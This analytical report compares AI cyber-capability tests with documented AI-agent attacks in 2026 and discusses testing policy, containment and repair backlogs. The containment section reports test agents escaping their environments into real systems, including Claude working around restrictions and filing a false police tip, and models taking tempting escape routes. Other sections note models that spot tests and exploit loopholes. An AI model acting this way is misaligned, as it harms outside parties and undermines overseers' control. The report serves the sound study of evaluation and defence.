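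The evidence on actual attacks is more mixed. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but the autumn campaigns with the best technical evidence were data thefts and espionage, which were serious for the victims but not devastating in the way the headlines implied. Lbath and colleagues, whose sources run to 7 November, found no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. CrowdStrike's later figure of almost half covers the looser category of "AI-assisted" attacks.

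The agencies also wrote that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Public records don't show this yet. For flaws that CISA lists as exploited within 90 days of disclosure, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to listing had been between two and five days every year since 2022. But their 2026 figure covers only flaws disclosed by mid-July, before the first known misuse of ARTEX, so it can't show whether attackers sped up in the autumn.

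A newer British forecast will be easier to check. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks open-weight models will probably have the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If no open-weight model can break into Zero Energy by the end of that year, the forecast will have been wrong.

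## Do the tests predict what attackers can do?

An open-weight model that breaks into Zero Energy in 2027 won't necessarily break into a well-defended company. Testers leave out some of the obstacles that real attackers meet, which makes models look more dangerous than they are, and some of the help that real attackers have, which makes models look less dangerous.

### Defenders, alarms and harmless machines

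In July 2026, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. An agent in a copy of the dental chain's network could guess ten thousand passwords for the payroll system without being stopped. At the real chain, the system would probably lock the account, and one of the three IT staff might disconnect the booking server. Storm-0940's software ran into such lockouts in October.

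How much the missing defences flatter a model depends on how good real defences are. AISI ran agents against a copy of its own working systems, with the same detection tools in place, and a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. (AISI also has a more advanced monitoring system.)

An attack can also be over before anyone responds to an alarm. In September 2026, an AI agent attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which reports software flaws to the people who can fix them. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) relays DIVD's account from the press. The agent used two previously unknown flaws and went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes. The attack was extremely noisy, generating more than 450,000 requests, but an alarm would have helped only if somebody could act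 on it within those 12 minutes.

Attackers can avoid some defences, as Vapor Panda did by looking for machines without CrowdStrike's security software. On those machines, the agents worked in conditions closer to an undefended test range than to a well-protected company.

Most test tasks also have a known solution, so an agent always has a reason to keep trying. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, call this a "presumption of guilt" and use a test called PACEbench to avoid it. PACEbench has 32 simulated environments. In 17 of them, the agent attacks one machine with one known flaw. Seven contain several machines, some of which may not be vulnerable, and five require the agent to get through one machine to reach the next. The last three protect the target with a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks.

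The researchers, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested ten models available by the end of January 2026. They gave each model up to five attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the scores of six of the models.

| Model | One flawed machine | Several machines | Chained machines | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% |
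| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen3-max | 35% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41% | 21% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% |

Every model in the table did worse on tasks with several machines. Many agents had trouble telling flawed machines from harmless ones and got stuck investigating the harmless ones. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the harmless machines may not explain the whole drop.

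Liu, Yu and colleagues write that no model succeeded against any of the three firewall-defended targets, but their published scores show one success each for three models. The overall scores include these successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's weighted total is 0.335, and it would be 0.269 if the model had failed all three tasks, so the written statement may be the mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier edition.

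Defended targets were hard for January's models, but that finding is already dated because GPT-6 Astra has broken into Zero Energy. PACEbench also has no human defenders. Its firewalls can block a request, but nobody sees the block and starts looking for the intruder.

Testing an agent only on machines that have a flaw overstates the danger to any one organisation, and it doesn't show how many victims an attacker could reach by trying many machines. If an agent breaks into 60% of flawed machines in a test, and one in a hundred real machines has the flaw, its chance of breaking into a randomly chosen machine is 0.6%, a hundredth of its test score. But if it tries 25,000 machines, about as many as the Zhuhai agent found in China for one product, it would get into about 150.

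### Help that attackers have

In AISI's July tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", then stalled. AISI notes that a model can stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A human attacker can help with both. If an agent controls the dental chain's booking server but doesn't read the maintenance file, its operator can tell it to in one message, and the agent can continue.

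AISI's ranges measure what an agent does alone, so a model that needs one hint can get the same score as a model that needs twenty. In AgentCyberRange, a Fudan University test, hints raised GPT-5.5's score inside networks by nearly half, which gives a rough idea of how much they help. Vapor Panda's operator probably gave better help than those hints, because a person can see where the agent is stuck.

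Testers also tend to examine one model at a time. *deepseek v4 thinks different* reports on ten simulated penetration tests in which DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1 together matched Claude Opus 4.7. The two open-weight models approached the tasks differently, so each could succeed where the other failed. The pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, which may account for part of the gain. Attackers already mix models, as Vapor Panda and the attacker of the South Korean banks did.

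A model's performance also depends on its scaffold. AISI uses a simple one to estimate time horizons, while ARTEX gives its planners and workers a shared record of facts, findings and goals. To measure how much ARTEX adds, a tester would have to run the same DeepSeek model with and without it.

Test agents may now have less internet access than attackers' agents. AISI used to give its test agents open access, to match the tools an attacker would have. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI discovered in July 2026 that some agents had taken action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. The controls were needed, but they could make test agents score lower than attackers' agents would, since attackers' agents can look for attack code online,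 as the Zhuhai agent did. Testers could reduce this effect by supplying offline copies of the same material.

Besides warning about weak elicitation, Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test may underestimate the ability of a model that behaves differently when tested, or credit a model that exploits a loophole with an attack it never carried out. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned about underestimates, which could leave a dangerous ability undetected until after release.

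### 2.5 million tokens and 1.4 billion

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it estimated time horizons in spring 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the planning agents alone read "on the order of" 1.4 billion tokens in one Vapor Panda intrusion, roughly 560 times as many. Trent gives the same figure, but both take it from CrowdStrike, so Trent doesn't independently confirm it.

The ratio also exaggerates the difference in work done, because agents reread their earlier notes and each rereading counts as input. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the notes and the agent rereads everything. Its total input after n steps is

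1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

The agent can take about 70 steps with 2.5 million tokens and about 1,670 steps with 1.4 billion. The attacker's agent has used 560 times as many tokens to take about 24 times as many steps.

Real scaffolds often shorten the notes, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the scaffold in this example never sends more than 100,000 tokens at a time, 1.4 billion tokens are enough for about 14,000 steps, or 200 times as many as AISI's limit allows. The actual ratio for Vapor Panda depends on how much of the shared record ARTEX's planners read each time.

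AISI's post doesn't specify whether its limit counts repeated text. If the limit counts only new text, the agent in this example could take 2,500 steps, compared with 1,670 steps on 1.4 billion tokens when everything it rereads is counted. The two token figures can be compared precisely only if they use the same counting rule.

The two figures also cover different jobs, since AISI's limit applies to one attempt at one puzzle and Vapor Panda's total covers an intrusion into an organisation. AISI's ranges are a closer match, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on them, which reduces the ratio to 14. But the 1.4 billion leaves out what the worker agents read and what all the agents wrote. It also describes only one intrusion, which may have been unusually large.

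Even a budget of this size is affordable. At the prices AISI gave in July, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. Vapor Panda may have paid a quite different amount, partly because it also used a second model.

AISI kept its low limit partly to compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest puzzles on every attempt under that limit. Once AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

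*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found steady gains on cyber ranges up to 100 million tokens, the most it tested. If that trend continued, going from 100 million to 1.4 billion tokens would add slightly more progress than going from 10 million to 100 million, which improved results by up to 59%.

When a model does better with a larger budget, the budget may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon more than tripled with a budget of ten million tokens, but *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* explains that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a second try. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, a second try raises its overall chance to 75% with the same budget per attempt.

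Token budgets seem to affect models' scores more than their ranking. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the same closed models whether they had 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per puzzle. A test with a low token limit can therefore be good enough to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, even though it poorly predicts how long an attack they can sustain.

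### Real attacks and test results compared

The table compares some abilities seen in the documented campaigns with what tests had shown. Each date marks the first clear example among the cases and tests covered so far, and earlier examples may exist.

| Ability | In real attacks | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Working through a network with human approval at key steps | September 2025, GTG-1002 | AISI's ranges measure agents without human help |
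| Completing a long attack alone | Google reported a "fully automated" attack in November 2026 | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Changing plan after a failure | May 2026, the Zhuhai agent | Weak in early 2026, strong in GPT-6 Astra by December |
| Finding unknown flaws | September 2026, the DIVD attack | By June 2026, in AgentCyberRange |
| Attacking hundreds of organisations at once | October 2026, Vapor Panda | Not measured by the main tests |
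| Avoiding detection | Attackers' frameworks were still noisy in November 2026 | About 52% for GPT-6 Astra in September |

Tests gave several months' warning of long attacks carried out without human help, and at least three months' warning of attacks that used previously unknown flaws. For attacks in which a person and an agent worked together, real cases came before the warning from tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues concluded from PACEbench that the reasoning needed to cross a complex network "remains beyond" AI agents. They finished testing more than four months after GTG-1002 had used Claude inside several real networks. Their conclusion can still be right, because GTG-1002's operators had built a framework to manage the attack and reviewed its key steps. But anyone who relied only on the test would have expected such campaigns to start later than they did.

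The same study found that agents tended to solve puzzles on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from errors. Just over three months after those tests ended, the Zhuhai agent recognised two dead ends and changed its plan each time. It used a DeepSeek model, not one of the leading closed models.

The Zhuhai operator, Vapor Panda, the attackers Hunt.io found in June and the attacker of the South Korean banks all relied mainly on DeepSeek. Test results would not have singled out its models as especially dangerous. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones". Signal and Syntax reports that in May CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models, though that estimate covered a range of subjects, not just cyber attacks.

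Attackers fall further behind the best closed models the longer they use the same model. V4-Pro did about as well on AISI's puzzles as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The attackers found in June were therefore using abilities that the best closed models had reached seven months earlier. If they still used V4-Pro in October, they were 11 months behind.

Attackers who used closed models weren't using the strongest ones either. Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. In the documented 2026 campaigns where investigators have identified the models, none were the strongest models tested that year. Safeguards and restricted access probably explain some of this. Price may also be a reason, and attackers may not have needed a stronger model because many targets were easy enough for a weaker one.

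Vapor Panda nevertheless got into foreign ministries with a set-up built mainly on DeepSeek. ARTEX, the operator's help, the second model and the huge token use may all have contributed, and it also helped that targets had left login keys unchanged for years. The public record doesn't show how much each factor mattered, but a standard test of a new model in a simple scaffold would miss nearly all of them.

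Testing only the newest closed model therefore gives early warning of what attackers may have several months later, but it doesn't measure what they can do with the models they already use. Those capabilities can change without a new model, as they did when ARTEX appeared. To track them, testers would also have to retest older and cheaper models whenever a new attack framework spreads. The model fees would be small. At July's prices, ten attempts with V4-Pro, at 1.4 billion tokens each, would cost about $170, about as much as one typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

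Such retests could ease what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Frontier tests provide early evidence, but little of it is about real attackers, and reports of real intrusions come after the harm. ARTEX was public from July 2026, so testers could have run DeepSeek's cheap Flash models inside it at least two months before CrowdStrike linked that combination to the bank thefts in South Korea.

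## Who tests models now, how often, and what would make testing faster?

None of the main company policies required anyone to run DeepSeek's models inside ARTEX in the summer of 2026. Companies and governments mostly test a model's cyber ability around its release and have few rules about testing it again when people find new ways to use it.

### When companies test

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May.

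| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyber ability | None | A "Critical Capability Level" | Three tiers |
| What prompts an assessment | The calendar: a risk report every three to six months | First outside release of a new model; later versions only after a material gain in ability | Release; the company may also assess during development and afterwards |
| Interval for repeating cyber tests | None | None | None given |

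Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyber attacks. The company still tests for cyber ability and publishes the results in the system cards for new models. It can also add other threats to its risk reports, which describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. So it could publish new cyber results every few months without changing the policy, though the policy does not require it to.

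Google uses a safety margin instead of a timetable. It sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The margin works only if Google has judged the pace of progress correctly, so Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. For a new version of a released model, Google first looks at general features such as size and benchmark scores. It runs another full assessment only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for release. This quick check could miss a change that matters mainly for hacking. For example, an update to Claude Mythos Preview let it complete a cyber range that the earlier version never had.

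OpenAI runs automated tests before release, and adds expert testing and outside evaluations when it has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better scaffolds may draw out more later. That is a good reason to test again, but OpenAI's account of its risk assessments doesn't give a date for retesting.

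OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines what happens after a model gets a high score. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development. A test can therefore come too late for a Critical model even if nobody outside the company has used it. One precaution, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, is to plan and evaluate as though every new model could reach High.

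### Government testers and the law

In the United States, CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The companies supply versions with weaker safeguards. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, when it signed the last three agreements (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

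President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order that asks developers for early access to their most capable models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. An earlier draft of the order specified 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of cyber ability (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

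Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three. Even a full month can be enough to run an existing test but too short to build a new one. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on a range it already had, but five months to build that range.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the scheme is voluntary and that the order contains a clause against using it to create mandatory licensing. The government can still put strong pressure on AI companies. Axios' July 2026 newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* mentions a 20-day dispute between Anthropic and the administration that led to the temporary shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also reports that leading AI companies were objecting to a "largely ad hoc" testing process.

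Outsiders can't tell whether the process has improved. The White House finalised its framework by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published test is easier to train for, but if the timetable is secret too, outsiders can't know whether the government ever retests a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly for verifiable evidence over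 "institutional faith".

AISI publishes more. It has published cyber results as new models appeared, not on a fixed schedule, and has sometimes had access to a model before its release, as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Binding law adds little on timing, and none of the deadlines below sets how often developers must repeat a cyber test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, they assess a model before putting it on the EU market and, for their most capable models, send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's abilities haven't changed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in September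 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

These laws also focus on disasters. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both laws, and the framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most intrusions documented in 2026 would probably fall below those thresholds.

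### Testing more often

The simplest change would be to retest the leading models at fixed intervals. If testers can accept results that are out by a factor of 1.5, AISI's faster estimate of progress implies retesting about every 2.7 months, so even the shorter end of Anthropic's reporting cycle would be slightly slow. Model fees are not an obstacle, since twelve runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, or $8,000 a year for quarterly tests. Staff time and new tasks cost more. Tests at fixed intervals make most sense in addition to tests at release, because they would show how far older models have improved with better scaffolds and larger token budgets.

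Testers could also retest whenever a new attack framework appears. The tokens would be cheap, but testers would first have to obtain the framework and isolate it.

Deciding which new hacking tools should trigger a test is harder than running the test. People often publish new tools, and few become important. Popularity would have been a poor signal for ARTEX, because fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, when criminals were already using it. The August misuse would have been a better signal, but investigators may have recognised it only later. Testers would not have to guess which frameworks will spread if they ran a quick first check on every plausible one, then a full test on any that clearly improved a model's results.

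Government institutes are better placed than AI companies to learn from attacks that use different companies' models. Google and OpenAI use what they learn from monitoring their own released models, but neither is likely to see attacks that run on DeepSeek.

Open-weight models need testing as soon as they come out, because nobody can withdraw them. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took about a week, which shows that fast testing is possible. Running the largest models privately takes expensive hardware. Testers can sometimes start before the weights are public. Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month before its weights. But when testers use a developer's own service, safeguards may hold the model back and the developer can see the test questions.

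Defenders can learn from a quick test result how long they have to prepare, though the result can't stop the release. It can also affect decisions about closed models. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can already do, so an outdated estimate of open-weight models' capabilities could distort that decision.

### Building tests and publishing results faster

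Tests built from real intrusions would have caught more of what the 2026 campaigns involved. Meserole told Congress that future evaluations should follow realistic threats, and recommended studies of how much a model helps human operators. CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda transcripts contain the agents' actions and the operator's instructions. A tester could rebuild part of the victim's network, start an agent at the point where the operator stepped in, and see whether it can get past that point without the operator's help. In the dental example, the test might begin on the booking server, just before someone tells the agent to read the maintenance file.

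The security company would first have to remove passwords, personal data and anything that identifies the victim, and it might need the victim's permission. An engineer would then have to guess at the parts of the network that the attacker never saw, because a transcript records only the attacker's route. Recovered transcripts also come mostly from careless attackers.

AI could do some of the preparation, but its safeguards may block it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyse an attack on its own systems. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Testers would probably need special access or an open-weight model.

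Generating ranges automatically could shorten the biggest delay, the months it takes to build one. AgentCyberRange already automates the later steps. Its software sets up the networks, connects different agents to them, resets everything between runs and checks claimed successes against evidence from the machines. But Liu and colleagues don't generate the eight networks automatically. A generator would have to produce meaningfully different networks, because a model could learn the pattern if the generator only moved the same password to a different file.

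An expert would also have to check each network for accidental shortcuts. AISI made a set-up mistake even on Zero Energy, which was a single range. If a generator made 100 networks overnight and one expert needed half a day to check each, the checking would take 50 working days. That is still faster per network than building by hand, but checking would limit how quickly new networks could be used.

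Publishing faster requires the least new technology. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September after more tests, so defenders had a warning 25 days before the firmer result. AISI could likewise announce within a day or two that a model has completed a range, then publish the analysis later. Early announcements risk false alarms. OpenAI reduced that risk by stating its uncertainty, and a few retractions would probably do less harm than regularly waiting weeks. An early notice can also leave out technical details that would help attackers.

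### People, errors and leaked tests

All these changes need people who understand both attacks and AI agents, and there are few of them. Even AISI needed outside help with its hardest range. AI companies also want people with these skills, as do the security firms that turned victims away in October. Government centres can share the work. Scale, an AI company, built a benchmark with what appears to be CAISI under a newer name, but it covers chemistry rather than cyber attacks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

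Hurried testers also make more mistakes. They may overrate a model by missing a shortcut that makes the task too easy, or underrate it by giving up when it needed a better scaffold. Quick automated tests are most useful for finding models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI uses some of its tests this way, and acknowledges that a high score alone doesn't prove a model has crossed a threshold. A sensible approach would be to run quick tests on every model and save the experts for those near a threshold.

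Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. OpenAI worried this had happened when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws, so memory alone did not explain its perfect score.

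New tasks of this kind soon become outdated, so testers have to keep making more. Tasks stay useful longer if they are kept secret. The AI Technology Evaluation, a platform from the US standards agency NIST, grades models on data that only the platform provides (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outsiders can't check secret tests. AgentCyberRange is public for that reason, and will probably become less useful sooner.

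Developers can also improve at a test without seeing its answers. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after extra training and with help from human experts. He considered the public tests "useless" by the end of 2025. Slater sells a competing form of testing, but Axios also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which similarly says that tests designed to last for years now "are saturated in months".

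### Keeping test agents contained

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cyber test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's live systems. According to Siddik, the test had no direct internet connection, only a controlled route for fetching software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for the public.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which models had reached real organisations' systems. The prompt described the exercise as an offline simulation, but the outside company's test environment was connected to the internet. AISI's agents also acted against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that these agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The three cases had different causes, so no single technical fix would have prevented them all. Siddik concludes that testers should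 treat the test environment as part of the security boundary. They should list every tool, password and outside connection an agent can reach, try the connections themselves before the run, and decide in advance who can stop it.

In a further disclosure on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of the actions was a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to the two months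 Anthropic took to detect and report it. That delay matters more than the tip, which the site had marked as spam. If a company is this slow to notice what its agents do, faster testing would mean more unnoticed actions.

Containment takes time away from testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, eight weeks after the press reported its incident. In the meantime it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those weeks. AISI hasn't said that the pause delayed its Astra results, but it probably did. Building offline copies of websites and attack code for isolated agents also takes time.

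*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its newest models. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also says that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, so monitoring a test with $10,000 of model use would add about $2,000.

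OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something suspicious. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring at that pace could limit the damage from an escape as fast as the 12-minute DIVD attack but might not prevent it, so isolating the test environment matters more.

Better-behaved models would also help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment and left tempting routes into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a model might behave differently in an environment its developer hasn't simulated.

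### Slowing the models instead

Testing could also catch up if companies developed new models more slowly. OpenAI's pause in August was a small example. Larger voluntary delays are unlikely to last, because a company that waits may lose ground to one that doesn't. Anthropic used to promise that it would meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what competitors did, and it gives this reason for dropping the promise. It now says it would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, Axios reported.

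Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law binding all the leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

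Evaluators inside a laboratory could start testing during training instead of waiting for a finished model. They would also see which scaffolds the company's staff use, and this should improve elicitation. It would be hard to find enough evaluators and to keep them independent of the people they work beside every day.

The waiting period would be long enough to run existing tests, but not to build a range like Zero Energy, so testers would still need to have harder tests ready before each major model arrived. The wait also applies to research inside the company, so it would not by itself delay a public release.

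David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Parts of the plan could have that effect, because Anthropic already has teams that assess risks and deal with outside testers, while a new company would have to hire them. The charge applies less to the waiting period, which would most hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. That could mean they share his concern, or that the rules would suit all the established companies. Exempting small developers until their models reach a set level of ability would answer much of the objection, and Anthropic's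 policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens.

A US law would not bind developers in China, whose open-weight models most of the documented attackers used. If American companies slowed down by two or three months and Chinese ones didn't, the American lead of four to seven months could shrink by a similar amount, leaving defenders with less warning. The effect might be smaller if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), because they would have to wait for the American models too. Meserole warned Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards.

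## Would faster testing reduce harm, and what else needs testing?

Faster testing reduces harm only if somebody acts differently because of a result. A developer can delay a model or strengthen its safeguards, and a defender can repair software sooner or watch a network more closely. Skeptics of faster testing can accept that the results are accurate but doubt that they change enough of these decisions.

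### The case for faster testing

A developer has the most freedom to act before it releases a model, and OpenAI acted at that stage with GPT-6 Astra. If the test results had arrived two months after an ordinary release, attackers could have spent those months trying to get past safeguards that OpenAI had designed for a weaker model.

Open-weight models can usually do what closed ones could some months earlier, so each week saved in testing closed models gives defenders another week of warning. A developer can also use a test result to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models to find flaws in important software. About 50 partners had Claude Mythos Preview from early April (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview's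 June successor, came out in November, so those partners had about seven months to use Mythos Preview first. Anthropic has since merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

Cost is another reason to test. Model fees for a year of quarterly runs on Zero Energy come to about a ninth of the smallest ransom demand in the 2025 extortion case. Even with staff costs included, the testing could pay for itself if a result helped prevent a few intrusions.

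### Old flaws and free models

The most common objection to faster testing is that basic security would do more good. CISA found that attack frameworks don't change attackers' techniques, and an update would have kept the group out of the dental chain's booking system whatever model the group used. CyberScoop reported that Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told a conference in March 2026 "Don't worry about the speed and capability" of AI attacks and recommended the traditional defences.

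But organisations also need to know how quickly to apply those defences, and testing can help them judge that. By September, FBI officials were saying that organisations had to install updates more often because flaws were being found faster, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. By the end of November, the bureau was telling organisations to "defend at machine speed". The basics also don't fully protect against attacks like the one on the Dutch vulnerability institute, which used two unknown flaws. No update exists for an unknown flaw, though internal boundaries and limited permissions can still slow an intruder.

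Another objection is that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whatever testers find. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, add that the developer cannot effectively update the model's safeguards either. This is a good reason not to expect testing to remove a dangerous model from circulation, but a weaker reason not to test, because results for a closed model can provide a warning before a comparable open one exists. The warning still has to reach people who can finish their repairs in time.

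### The repair backlog

Project Glasswing provides the best public evidence on repairs. In the project, Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the people who maintain it. The table shows the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard.

| Stage | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
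| Candidates those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The stages don't form a single line, because 3,225 of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers without an outside review.

The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, by VulnCheck's count, maintainers had been told of another 4,866. The two figures add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total for reported flaws, so the sources differ only on how many have been fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard's 629 includes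 every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

The choice of count affects the trend even more than the total. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's figure rose by 208, from the 421 cited in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even the dashboard's higher figures show a serious backlog. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. By November, the fixed share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 100 fixes a month, clearing them would take more than three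 years, even with no new reports.

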